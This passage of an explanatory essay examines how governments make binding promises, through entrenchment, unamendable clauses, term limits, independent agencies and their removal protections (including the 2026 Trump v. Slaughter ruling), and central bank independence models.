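British law starts from the opposite position. In 1919 Parliament set the compensation for owners whose land the state took, and provided that inconsistent rules would have no effect. In 1925 it passed a housing Act that paid less for slum property. An owner argued in *Ellen Street Estates v Minister of Health* (1934) that the 1919 terms still applied, but the Court of Appeal held that the later Act prevailed. The judges said Parliament cannot bind itself even on the form that later laws must take. For the recipient of a promise, C is then only what it takes to win an ordinary vote.

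Some lawyers reply that Parliament can change how its successors make decisions, even though it cannot limit what they decide. The law already defines what counts as an Act of Parliament, so Parliament could change the definition to require a referendum on certain subjects. This "manner and form" argument succeeded in New South Wales. In 1929 the state's parliament provided that abolishing its upper house would require a referendum, and so would repealing that requirement. A new Labor government tried to do both without a referendum. In *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan*, the Australian High Court and then the Privy Council in London stopped it. Voters rejected abolition in 1961, and the upper house still exists.

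New South Wales, however, had a higher law above it, a British statute of 1865 requiring colonial legislatures to follow whatever manner and form the law prescribed. Westminster has nothing above it. Its Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 required two-thirds of all MPs to agree to an early election. On 28 October 2019 Boris Johnson's motion for one won 299 votes, well short of the 434 he needed. The next day the Commons passed a short bill that set an election date anyway, for which a simple majority was enough. (With Labour's support it won 438 votes, so it would have met the old threshold as well.)

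American courts also repeat the maxim that one legislature cannot bind the next. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule attack it in *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002). They find no good basis for it in the text or structure of the United States Constitution, and they point out that legislatures routinely limit their successors' choices by borrowing money, signing long contracts or building dams. If those methods are acceptable, they argue, a statute that explicitly restricts its own repeal should be too, since it can solve the same problems of time inconsistency.

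John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport object, in *Symmetric Entrenchment* (2003), to letting a simple majority entrench a law, because a party with 51 percent of the seats could then pass a law that only 67 percent could repeal. They would allow entrenchment only for laws passed by a supermajority. This condition would also make such promises more durable, because fewer people would want to undo a law that both main parties voted for. A contract or a loan has a further advantage over the kind of statute Posner and Vermeule want, because the other side can often sue for money even when it cannot stop the breach.

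### Why the powerful obey

All of these devices need judges who will apply them and a government that will obey the judges. In *Parchment and Politics* (2011), the legal scholar Daryl Levinson asks why people with soldiers, money and votes should obey a piece of parchment. If the answer is that courts enforce it, we still have to explain why those people obey the courts, which have no soldiers either.

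Part of his answer is that people invest in institutions. German state premiers, their officials and the members of their party branches have built careers on the division into states. They would lose a great deal if the states were abolished, so they would defend the division even without Article 79(3). On this view, a rule becomes stronger as more people come to depend on it, which means a new rule is weak.

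Another part is coordination, where Levinson builds on Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). In Weingast's model, a ruler faces two groups of citizens and needs the support of at least one. If the ruler abuses one group and both resist, the abuse fails. If only the victims resist, the abuse succeeds and their effort is wasted. The ruler therefore tries to abuse one group while keeping the other content.

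Some invented figures show what the second group has to weigh. Resisting costs each group 1, and an abuse costs its victims 4. The ruler has attacked group A, and group B reckons there is an even chance that it will be next. If B helps now, it pays 1. If its own turn comes and A returns the favour, B loses only the 1 it spends on resisting, rather than 4, which saves it 3. Let q be the probability that A does return the favour. Looking one round ahead, B should help if

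½ × q × 3 > 1,

that is, if q is more than two-thirds. B's decision depends largely on what it expects A to do, so the same country can settle into mutual defence or into mutual indifference.

A written limit can raise q, because if both groups agree beforehand on what counts as an abuse, each can expect the other to recognise one. Weingast's main example is England before and after 1688. Whigs and Tories disagreed about the limits of royal power, so Charles II could move against the Whigs with Tory support. James II then alienated both, and after removing him they wrote down a list of things no king could do.

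Unamendable clauses are an attempt to raise C in the inequality G < C + P, while Weingast's argument concerns P, the penalty. Under his model, an unamendable clause will fail if nobody would punish its repeal, and the threat of punishment by enough people will protect even a rule that parliament could easily repeal.

### Sixty attempts to outstay a term limit

Presidential term limits are a good test because they are clear and the person they restrain usually has a lot of power. Versteeg and colleagues studied 234 presidential terms in 106 countries that were due to end between 2000 and 2018. They found 60 attempts to evade the limit, of which 40 succeeded. A few of the attempts were meant to benefit a former or future president rather than the sitting one.

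| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Having courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor whom the president expects to control | 6 | 2 |
| Adopting a new constitution and restarting the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delaying the election | 3 | 3 |

No president in the 60 cases ignored the constitution outright. Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins's *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (2011) lists nine earlier cases in which presidents did, from Costa Rica in 1870 to Eritrea in 1993. Versteeg and colleagues think presidents now avoid open breaches because anyone can count to two terms and would recognise the violation. China's government routinely violates the constitution's guarantee of free speech without amending it, but it did amend the term limit in 2018 so that Xi Jinping could stay. This fits Weingast's argument that clear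 limits are easier to defend, although presidents have also found ways to blur them.

The failures support him more directly. Of the 15 failed amendments, 12 met popular resistance, the president's own party blocked two, and a court stopped one. In Malawi in 2002, a proposal to abolish the limit fell three votes short of the two-thirds it needed. Churches, students, businesses, foreign donors and opposition parties then joined forces. When President Bakili Muluzi proposed a single extra term instead, the proposal never reached a vote. In Paraguay in 2017, two former presidents from rival parties, who also wanted to run again, supported the president's attempt. Protesters set fire to the Congress building, the Catholic Church opposed the plan, and the president gave up.

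These figures do not show how often resistance works, because the study did not count failed protests in the same way. Cameroon's president Paul Biya faced riots over his amendment in 2008, used force that left dozens dead, and got the amendment passed. The study also classifies successes generously. The table counts Senegal's Abdoulaye Wade as a success because he persuaded the constitutional court that a new constitution had restarted the count of his terms, but the opposition united behind one candidate and he lost the 2012 election.

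Levinson's point about investment helps explain the two cases in which the president's own party rebelled, Zambia and Nigeria. Ambitious politicians wait years for a chance at the presidency, and a president who refuses to leave makes that wait worthless. A term limit can also work by making it easier for a president to accept leaving. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarians more readily obey a ban on consecutive terms than a permanent ban, because they may return later. The chance of returning lowers G in the inequality.

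Courts have a poor record of enforcing term limits. Versteeg and colleagues found that judges had helped in about 30 percent of the successful evasions and had stopped only one attempt, in Colombia in 2010. The Constitutional Court there blocked a referendum on a third term for Álvaro Uribe, and he stepped down despite approval ratings reported as high as 90 percent. Uribe could still have called an assembly to write a new constitution, but he could not be sure of controlling it. His former defence minister was also well placed to succeed him, so his side lost less than he did by obeying the court.

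Niger's court had tried to do the same a year earlier, on stronger legal grounds, because the constitution made the term limit unamendable. President Mamadou Tandja dismissed the judges, ruled by decree, held his referendum and adopted a new constitution without the limit. Unions and opposition parties protested, and foreign governments froze aid. In February 2010 the army overthrew him. The next constitution restored the unamendable limit and lasted until another coup in 2023.

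Most of the people who defended term limits had their own interests to protect, such as a chance at the presidency or at government contracts. Foreign creditors and others outside the electorate cannot expect similar help unless breaking a promise made to them would also threaten voters.

### Honduras, 2015

The Honduran constitution of 1982 gave its presidential term limit unusually strong protection. It allowed a president one four-year term, made that rule unamendable, and barred from public office anyone who proposed changing it. In 2009, when President Manuel Zelaya planned a vote on calling a constituent assembly, the army removed him with the support of Congress and the Supreme Court.

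On 22 April 2015 the constitutional chamber of Honduras's Supreme Court struck out the presidential term limit and the clauses protecting it. Landau (2015) writes in *Honduras* that the country went from some of the world's toughest presidential term limits to none. The petitioners were a former president and fifteen members of Congress. The judges agreed that the limit violated rights to free expression and political participation under human rights treaties that Honduras had ratified before 1982. They said a pressing public need could justify such a restriction, but found that it no longer did, partly because the country had since held ten successful elections.

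Landau and Sheppard, in *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber's Decision Erasing Presidential Term Limits*, consider the reasoning weak. Even if free speech required the court to remove the ban on proposing a change, which was the oddest part of the rule, that gave no reason to remove the term limit itself. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights also rejected the central claim in 2021, advising that there is no human right to indefinite re-election.

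The ruling reversed the purpose of the Indian doctrine, which courts had developed to protect a constitution's original core against later amendments. *From an unconstitutional constitutional amendment to an unconstitutional constitution* (Landau, Dixon and Roznai, 2019) examines how the Honduran judges used similar ideas against the original text. An unamendable clause gives the final say to whoever interprets it, and in December 2012 the Honduran Congress had dismissed four of the chamber's five judges and chosen replacements. Juan Orlando Hernández, then president of Congress, won the country's presidency in 2013 and, thanks to the ruling, a second term in 2017.

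The clause may even have made capturing the court more attractive. Because amendment was forbidden, a politician who wanted a second term had to replace the constitution or persuade a handful of judges, and persuading the judges was easier. *Term Limits Manipulation across Latin America*, Landau's wider survey of five countries for ConstitutionNet, concludes that constitutional design is "unlikely to offer a simple answer".

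### Whether a later people will feel bound

In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but not burden the next. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time.

The Corwin Amendment shows the force of his objection. In March 1861, the United States Congress tried to keep slave states in the Union by approving an amendment that would have barred any later amendment letting Congress interfere with slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and the southern states that had already seceded did not come back. If enough states had ratified it, hardly anyone today would think that later Americans should have kept the promise.

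Jeremy Waldron gives the objection a different basis in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Ulysses at the mast is out of his mind, so his crew are right to ignore him, but citizens who want to change an inherited rule have usually thought about it and disagree. Waldron compares them to a woman who settles on a religious belief, locks up her theological library and gives a friend the key. If she later has doubts and asks for the key back, a friend who refuses is taking sides between two of her considered views.

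Madison replied to Jefferson in 1790 that the living also inherit what the dead have built or defended, and can fairly inherit some of the cost. He added that if all laws expired on a fixed date, nobody could rely on property or contracts as the date approached. Stephen Holmes develops this in *Passions and Constraint* (1995), arguing that rules about elections and offices give people powers they would otherwise lack, much as the rules of grammar let them speak. A generation that had to agree on voting rules before it could vote on anything else would be less free than one that inherited them.

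Holmes's argument works well for procedures but less well for promises to pay or to leave someone alone, because these promises don't enable later voters to do anything new. Madison's argument about inherited benefits fits these promises better. Later generations have a reason to feel bound while they can see what they got in return, but that reason weakens as the benefit becomes more distant or comes to seem unjust.

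After India's independence in 1947, more than five hundred princes handed over their states, and in return many received tax-free annual payments, which the constitution of 1950 guaranteed. In 1970 Indira Gandhi's government tried to end the payments, but its amendment fell one vote short in the upper house, and the Supreme Court struck down a presidential order meant to achieve the same result. Gandhi's party then won 352 of the 518 seats in the lower house at the 1971 election, and Parliament abolished the payments by amendment that December. The princes had given up their armies and territory more than twenty years earlier, so they had little left to bargain with, and most voters saw no reason to go on paying them. In 1993 the Supreme Court ruled that the guarantee had not been part of the constitution's basic structure.

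## Independent agencies and protection from dismissal

Amendment rules and unamendable clauses limit what politicians may decide. A government can also bind itself by handing decisions to an independent agency, a public body whose heads do not take orders from the elected government. Many countries use such agencies to regulate telephone prices, electricity, broadcasting or nuclear safety. Delegation binds a government only if the agency's heads do not share the government's temptation to break its promises and the government cannot easily replace them.

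Suppose a company has spent 500 million on a telephone network, which, like the carmaker's factory, can't be moved. An election is two years away, and ministers would win votes by forcing prices down to a level that covers the network's running costs but never repays the 500 million. An unelected regulator gains little from the price cut. If the law gives her the power to set prices, ministers have to overrule or replace her before they can cut them. The cost of doing so is C in the inequality G < C + P.

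### Why governments delegate

In *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001), the political scientist Giandomenico Majone separates two reasons for delegating. One is that a minister lacks time or expertise, in which case he wants a delegate who will decide as he would. The other is that he wants investors to believe his promises. He then needs a delegate with different priorities, since one who shared his would give in to the same temptation to break them. Majone compares this second kind of delegate to a trustee, who holds the power outright. Such an agency has to make decisions that ministers often dislike if it is to reassure investors, but those decisions also give ministers reasons to get rid of it.

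Terry Moe describes a more self-interested motive in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989). The party in power expects its opponents to win an election eventually and take over any agency it has created, so it uses long terms of office and detailed procedures to protect the agency from all politicians, including itself. In the United States, the losing side usually also has some say in the design, and it bargains for features that make the agency slow or weak. Moe concludes that neither side designs these agencies to work well.

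Murray Horn treats the same behaviour as a kind of trade in *The Political Economy of Public Administration* (1995). Groups that benefit from a law will give its sponsors more support if the benefit is likely to outlast the next election. In return, legislators accept less control over the agency. This puts it beyond their opponents' reach, but the legislators can't control it either, so it may drift away from what they wanted.

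Majone argues that governments create independent agencies to restrain themselves, whereas Moe argues that politicians create them mainly to restrain their successors. Both motives probably played a part in most agencies. The balance between them matters to an investor because an agency that protects one party's victory becomes a target at the first change of government, as Elster's revised view of constitutions implies.

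### The protections and the ways round them

Drafters start with how an agency's heads are appointed. If two bodies must agree on the appointments, neither can easily fill the agency with loyalists. In the United States, the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and the law often limits how many members may come from one party. But a hostile government can leave seats empty. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees, lacked enough members to decide them from January 2017 to March 2022. More than 3,000 cases piled up, although Congress had not changed the board's powers.

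Long, staggered terms make a government wait to gain control of a board. Suppose a board has five members with seven-year terms, and one term expires every 1.4 years. A new president who faces five opponents would gain a majority with his third appointment, between 2.8 and 4.2 years after taking office. That is too late for the election in two years in the telephone example. G would have run out by the time ministers could order the price cut, so they would gain nothing from it. Staggering works less well if some members already agree with the president, since with two allies on the board he may need only one vacancy.

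A government that does not want to wait for vacancies can add seats. In 1990 Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, persuaded Congress to enlarge the Supreme Court from five judges to nine, which gave him a friendly majority without any dismissals. Legislators can also enlarge a commission unless a higher law fixes its size.

For-cause protection is a rule that an office-holder may be dismissed only for stated reasons, such as misconduct. It stops a government from firing a regulator over policy if courts examine the reasons. A government can still invent a cause, or dismiss the official anyway and leave him to sue. It can also abolish the office. In 2012 Hungary replaced the office of data protection commissioner with a new authority, which ended commissioner András Jóri's term early. The European Union's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that this broke EU law, but Jóri did not get his job back.

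Separate funding protects an agency from the annual budget, but it gives little protection against a head who wants to shrink the agency or a legislative majority willing to pass an ordinary law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices American lenders, is funded by the Federal Reserve rather than by yearly votes in Congress. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed nothing for the next quarter. That July, Congress nearly halved the maximum the bureau could draw.

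A narrow mandate makes it easier to see when an agency departs from its task. A regulator who must let an efficient company earn a normal return has less room for favours than one who must serve "the public interest". But legislators can rewrite the mandate or give the task to another body. Poland's constitution protects the National Broadcasting Council, so in 2016 the governing Law and Justice party kept the council but gave a new body the power to choose the heads of public television. Donald Tusk's government later could not get a new law past the president, so it used the state's rights as the broadcaster's shareholder to remove those managers.

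### When investors believe a regulator

Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994). They found that companies invested where three conditions all held: rules limited the regulator's discretion, restraints made those rules hard to change, and courts or similar bodies enforced both the rules and the restraints. A regulator's formal independence did not produce any of these conditions.

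Jamaica has regulated its telephone company both with and without firm legal limits on the government's discretion. A few years after independence, it set up a utilities commission on the American model, with wide discretion over prices. In the United States, courts have long protected a utility's right to a fair return, and companies can challenge a commission's decisions through established procedures. Jamaica's commission had no comparable limits. Disputes over prices followed, investment suffered, and the state took over the telephone company in 1975. When Jamaica privatised the company in the late 1980s, the government wrote the permitted rate of return into its licence, as a contract that the courts could enforce. Investment then recovered.

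Five countries are a small sample, and much else changed in Jamaica between the 1960s and the 1980s. A licence that guarantees a generous return would attract some money even from investors who were unsure the guarantee would be honoured. Such a licence is also expensive for customers, who pay for the guarantee even if the company is badly run. Still, the Jamaican reversal is hard to reconcile with the idea that independence alone reassures investors. Britain's regulator had more discretion than Jamaica's licence allowed, but it could not change a company's licence unless the company agreed or the regulator referred the matter to a separate competition body.

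Much of an agency's C in the inequality comes from the courts. A government that would ignore a judge would also readily dismiss a regulator. Where judges protect investors, a contract may work about as well as an agency.

### How long agencies last

Government agencies have a reputation for permanence, partly because *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Herbert Kaufman, 1976) found that 148 of the 175 American federal agencies that existed in 1923 were still there in 1973. Kaufman's method missed any agency that was created after 1923 and disappeared before 1973. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (David Lewis, 2002) corrected for this by following agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 62 percent of them had ended. That figure includes some agencies that governments reorganised beyond recognition, so an agency's work did not always stop when the agency ended.

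Lewis found that abolition was more likely when an agency's political opponents came to power, as Moe's account would predict. He and Daniel Carpenter found in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004) that the yearly risk of abolition rises during an agency's early life and then falls. An agency's age therefore helps an investor judge a promise that rests on it, since a new agency has yet to pass through the years when abolition is most likely.

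Agencies with more protection from the president also lasted longer, according to Lewis's *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design* (2004). Some of that difference may come from selection, since Congress is more likely to protect an agency that already has powerful supporters. Survival can also overstate independence, because an agency can keep its name, staff and building after it has lost its independence. The Federal Trade Commission is the clearest example.

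### Humphrey's Executor and its slow erosion

Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to stop unfair business practices. It has five commissioners who serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The president may remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office."

Franklin Roosevelt tested that rule in 1933 when he tried to remove William Humphrey, a commissioner whom his predecessor had appointed and who had called the agency a "bureaucracy gone insane". Roosevelt asked him to resign and, when Humphrey refused, fired him without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), a unanimous Supreme Court sided with the estate. The Court had held nine years earlier that presidents may dismiss executive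 officials freely, but it said the FTC was different because its work was "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative" and involved no part of the executive power.

Congress soon relied on the ruling. Within weeks, the House added removal protection to the bill that created the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which settles disputes between employers and unions, and dozens of similar agencies followed. But the Court's reasoning lost support over time. Most lawyers now regard making rules and suing companies as executive work, and the Court narrowed the precedent for decades before overruling it.

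| Year | Case | What the Supreme Court decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1926 | *Myers* | A president may dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent |
| 1935 | *Humphrey's Executor* | Congress may protect FTC commissioners from dismissal without cause |
| 1958 | *Wiener* | Members of a war claims commission have similar protection |
| 1988 | *Morrison* | An independent prosecutor may have protection, but the FTC's powers now look at least partly executive |
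| 2010 | *Free Enterprise Fund* | Congress may not stack one layer of protection on another |
| 2020 | *Seila Law* | An agency with a single head may not have this protection |
| 2021 | *Collins* | The same applies to the housing finance regulator |
| 2026 | *Slaughter* | FTC commissioners lose their protection, and the 1935 precedent falls |

### Trump v. Slaughter

By early 2025 the FTC had two Republican and two Democratic commissioners. In March, Donald Trump fired the Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging misconduct. He told them that their service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities and that Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president the executive power, allowed him to remove them.

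Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered her reinstatement in July. An appeals court refused to suspend the order because the 1935 case concerned the same agency and the same statutory wording, but the Supreme Court suspended it on 22 September in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2025). The Court had already let Trump remove members of other boards through similar interim orders, and Justice Elena Kagan objected that such orders were handing him control of the agencies before the Court had ruled on the law. Slaughter spent most of the case out of office, despite winning in both lower courts.

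On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled against her by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), runs as follows:

1. The Constitution gives the whole executive power to one president.
2. Officials who exercise that power do so on his behalf, so he must be able to dismiss them at will.
3. The FTC makes binding rules, punishes companies and brings lawsuits, all of which are executive acts.
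4. Congress therefore had no power to protect its commissioners, and whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor* is overruled.

Roberts's answer on reliance matters most for judging a government's promise. Slaughter argued that Congress had spent decades building agencies on the strength of the 1935 ruling. Roberts replied that this was "precisely the problem", because Congress cannot acquire a power by using it for a long time. He thought the public's interest in knowing whom to blame outweighed that reliance. Voters cannot vote out the members of an independent commission, which is a real drawback of protecting them from dismissal even if the case was wrongly decided.

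Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, accused the majority of pulling a "bait and switch" on Congress, which had given agencies great powers on the understanding that presidents would not control them. Congress cannot easily take those powers back, since a president would veto the bill and an override needs two-thirds of both houses. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, shared some of this worry and asked whether Congress would have delegated so much had it foreseen the result. But his remedy is to return legislative and judicial powers to Congress and the courts.

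Sotomayor also pointed out how much the other protections had depended on this one. A limit on how many seats one party can hold means little if the president can fire every commissioner from the other party, and he could also end a seven-year term early. The FTC had only two commissioners left, both Republicans.

Congress never repealed the removal clause. A repeal would have needed majorities in both houses and, in practice, 60 of 100 senators to end debate. The reinterpretation needed only five of nine justices, and Trump had appointed three of the six who voted for it. The president therefore avoided almost all the obstacles that the drafters of 1914 had put in the way of a repeal. Undoing the decision would be far harder than reaching it, because it would take a constitutional amendment or a Court willing to change its mind again.

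The protection nevertheless lasted 91 years, far longer than the typical national constitution. Someone who relied on it for a ten-year investment in 1935 or 1985 lost nothing when it later collapsed. The Court had doubted the reasoning in 1988 and had refused to extend it since 2010, so a careful observer could have seen well before 2025 that the protection was becoming less reliable. This record is less reassuring for a party that needs a promise to last for several generations, because such a party cannot withdraw when the warning signs appear.

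### Which agencies lost protection

The ruling covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says it will probably reach dozens of bodies that issue rules, decide cases or sue. The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court expands Trump’s power over the federal bureaucracy* puts the number of comparable regulators at roughly two dozen, while Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey’s Executor Overturned* (2026) cites an estimate that as many as 48 agencies had removal protection. Sotomayor's examples include the regulators of nuclear power, energy and consumer products. The Court did not rule on the position of specialist judges, such as those of the Tax Court, and it exempted the Federal Reserve in a separate case.

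Lower courts have since begun to apply the rule elsewhere. On 19 October the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of Gwynne Wilcox, whom Trump had removed from the NLRB with more than three years of her term left. The refusal sets no precedent, but it leaves in place an appeals court ruling that Congress cannot protect the board's members from dismissal, as the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won’t Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal* notes. The board now has a 3–1 Republican majority. According to the National Law Review's *End of the Line*, employers can expect labour law to shift faster after elections because presidents no longer have to wait for members' terms to expire.

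The law lets the president fire members of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. Judge Dabney Friedrich found that Trump had broken that law when he fired Alvin Brown in 2025, but she still dismissed Brown's lawsuit. *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, explains that after *Slaughter* the restriction remains in the statute but no longer constrains anyone.

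Ordinary civil servants still have some protection. *Judge* (Wagner, 2026) reports that Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, rejected the administration's claim that Article II overrides the civil service law. Furman thought accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system." The issue remains open, and CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* describes a separate appeal over two dismissed immigration judges. Even if the civil service law survives, employees normally take their complaints to the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members the president can now, it appears, remove at will. Employees would then be challenging the administration before people whose jobs depend on the president. The National Law Review's *At-Will Agencies, Vulnerable Insiders* warns that a president could replace members who rule against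 him.

### What still holds

One protection did hold in November. Congress had required a separate advisory board to approve any removal of the director of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster. Trump had fired six of the board's seven members on returning to office and left their seats vacant, so no working board could give approval when officials then tried to remove the director, Michael Abramowitz. The appeals court in Washington ruled unanimously for him, according to RedState's *You're Fired! Not So Fast, Says DC Circuit in Voice of America* (2026). The court reasoned that the requirement respects the president's authority because he can dismiss the board members whose approval is needed.

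The administration had in effect fired the people whose consent it needed. It can nominate replacements, but the Senate must confirm them, so the rule adds the Senate to C without forbidding the dismissal. The rule is therefore formally weaker than for-cause protection. It survived because the president still has the final say, though indirectly.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also require a minimum number of members before an agency may act, or a supermajority vote that includes someone from the minority party. A president can fire the minority members, so the supermajority rule would work only if the law required a supermajority of all seats, including vacant ones. For example, if FTC decisions needed four votes out of five seats and no party could hold more than three, a one-party FTC could not decide anything.

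Such rules can stop an agency from acting but cannot make it act. They suit a promise to leave someone alone, such as not cutting a company's prices or revoking its licence, because a board with no members can do neither. They do not protect a promise to pay, hear complaints or punish rule-breakers, because a government can prevent the agency from doing these things by leaving its seats empty.

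## Central bank independence and currency boards

Economists have studied central banks more closely than any other kind of independent agency. A central bank sets interest rates, which affect borrowing and therefore how fast prices rise. The promise it protects, low inflation, is easier to test than a promise to treat telephone companies fairly, because anyone can check the inflation rate every month.

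### Why inflation tempts an honest government

Kydland and Prescott used inflation as one of their examples in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon developed it in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (1983). Workers and firms agree on wages before they know how fast prices will rise. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labour turns out cheaper than planned, so firms hire more people and produce more. In symbols,

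y = ȳ + b(π − πᵉ) + ε.

Here y is output and ȳ is its normal level, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. The number b measures how strongly surprise inflation raises output, and ε is a shock that nobody can foresee, such as a bad harvest. The government dislikes inflation, but it would also like output to exceed its normal level by an amount k, perhaps because taxes discourage work. It tries to minimise the loss

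L = ½π² + ½λ(y − ȳ − k)²,

where λ is the weight it gives to output. The result takes four steps:

1. Putting the first equation into the second gives L = ½π² + ½λ[b(π − πᵉ) + ε − k]².
2. By the time the government chooses π, people have already settled their wages, so it takes πᵉ as given. Its best choice satisfies π + λb[b(π − πᵉ) + ε − k] = 0.
3. The public can work this out too. Shocks average zero, so people who forecast correctly on average expect inflation of λbk.
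4. Inflation therefore matches expectations on average, and output averages ȳ.

The government ends up with average inflation of λbk and no extra output to show for it.

If λ = 0.5, b = 1 and k = 4 percent, average inflation is 2 percent. Leaving shocks aside, if the government promised zero inflation and everyone believed it, its best policy would be inflation of 1.33 percent, which would raise output by the same amount. If people came to expect 1.33 percent, the government would choose 1.78 percent, and so on up to 2 percent, where the harm from a little more inflation would equal the benefit. The government's loss at that point is 6, compared with 4 if it could bind itself to zero inflation.

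In the inequality G < C + P, G is the gain from breaking a believed promise of zero inflation. It equals 1.33, because the government's loss falls from 4 to 2.67. Barro and Gordon's *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983) examines whether reputation could make P large enough. If the public distrusts the government for one year after it cheats, the government's loss that year is 6 instead of 4. This penalty of 2 deters cheating only if the government cares about next year at least two-thirds as much as this year, and a minister facing an election in the spring may care less than that.

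Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, objected in *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998) that he and his colleagues had never tried to push output above normal. That would make k zero, so λbk would also be zero and the problem would disappear. He may well be right about central bankers, but in the theory the problem still arises if politicians want the extra output and can influence the people who set interest rates.

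### Choosing a banker who isn't tempted

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff proposes appointing a central banker who cares less about output than the government does. If the weight she puts on output, λ, is 0.1, average inflation falls from 2 percent to 0.4 percent. But a smaller λ also means she does less to cushion output against shocks. Output is ȳ + ε/(1 + λb²), where ȳ is its normal level, ε is the shock and b is the effect of surprise inflation on output.

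Carl Walsh tried to avoid that drawback in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (1995). The central banker in his model shares the government's preferences but faces a penalty, in salary or otherwise, for each point of inflation. A penalty of λbk per point, which is 2 in the example, exactly cancels the temptation to inflate and leaves her free to respond to shocks as the government would.

The table compares these arrangements after a shock that would cut output by 3 percent if nobody responded. The last column gives the government's average loss, calculated with its own λ of 0.5, if shocks have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

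| Who sets policy | Average inflation | Inflation after the shock | Output after the shock | Government's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government (λ = 0.5) | 2% | 3% | −2% | 6.67 |
| Rogoff's banker (λ = 0.1) | 0.4% | 0.7% | −2.7% | 4.92 |
| A banker who cares only about inflation (λ = 0) | 0% | 0% | −3% | 5.00 |
| Walsh's banker (λ = 0.5 and a penalty of 2) | 0% | 1% | −2% | 4.67 |

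The banker who cares only about inflation does slightly worse than one who still gives output some weight, which Rogoff proved holds in general.

New Zealand has come closest to Walsh's contract. Under a 1989 law, the central bank's governor agreed an inflation target with the finance minister, who could have him dismissed for missing it. Inflation rose above the target band of 0 to 2 percent in the mid-1990s, but the governor, Don Brash, kept his job. The coalition that took office after the 1996 election then raised the top of the band to 3 percent. Forgiving a small miss was probably sensible, but it shows that Walsh's penalty depends on the government being willing to impose it.

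### Escape clauses

Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) keeps Rogoff's banker but lets the government overrule her if it accepts a penalty. Suppose the penalty is 2, in the same units as the loss, and people expect inflation of 0.4 percent. In a normal year the government would gain 0.85 by taking over, so it leaves her alone. After the shock of −3 it would gain 2.41, which exceeds the penalty. The banker anticipates this and raises inflation from 0.67 to 0.83 percent, just enough that the government no longer benefits from taking over. As a result, the government never overrules her, and she gives in to it only when the shock is large.

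Canada has had a similar arrangement since 1967, after a public quarrel between the government and an earlier central bank governor. The finance minister may order the bank to change its policy, but must put the order in writing and publish it, which makes the power politically difficult to use. No minister has ever used it.

Michael Bordo and Finn Kydland interpret the gold standard similarly in *The Gold Standard as a Rule* (1995). Britain promised to exchange banknotes for a fixed weight of gold, suspended the promise in 1797 during the war with France, and restored it at the old rate in 1821. Holders of British debt could tolerate the suspension because they could see that there was a war. An escape clause does much less harm to a promise if the other side can verify the emergency. If the clause depends on the government's own opinion of its difficulties, the government has an excuse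 whenever G is large.

### The government can take the power back

Bennett McCallum raised the central objection to all these schemes in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995). A contract with the central banker works only if the government enforces it, and the government still has the temptation the contract was meant to remove. Delegation moves the problem from choosing inflation to choosing whether to respect the delegation. Henrik Jensen formalized this in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation* (1997). In his model, a government can redo the delegation, at some cost, after the public has formed its expectations.

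The running example makes the point with numbers. Let p be the average inflation that the central bank is supposed to deliver. If the public believes it, and the government then takes over for a year, its gain is (2 − p)²/3. That comes to 1.33 when p is zero and 0.85 when p is 0.4 percent. The public will believe in p only if the gain is smaller than C + P, so the lowest believable rate is

p = 2 − √[3(C + P)].

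If the government faces no penalty for breaking the arrangement, people expect 2 percent inflation, the same as if it had never delegated monetary policy. A penalty of 0.3 lowers expected inflation to about 1 percent, and a penalty of 1.33 is needed to make zero inflation believable. The banker's preferences and the wording of her contract can lower expected inflation only as far as the penalty allows.

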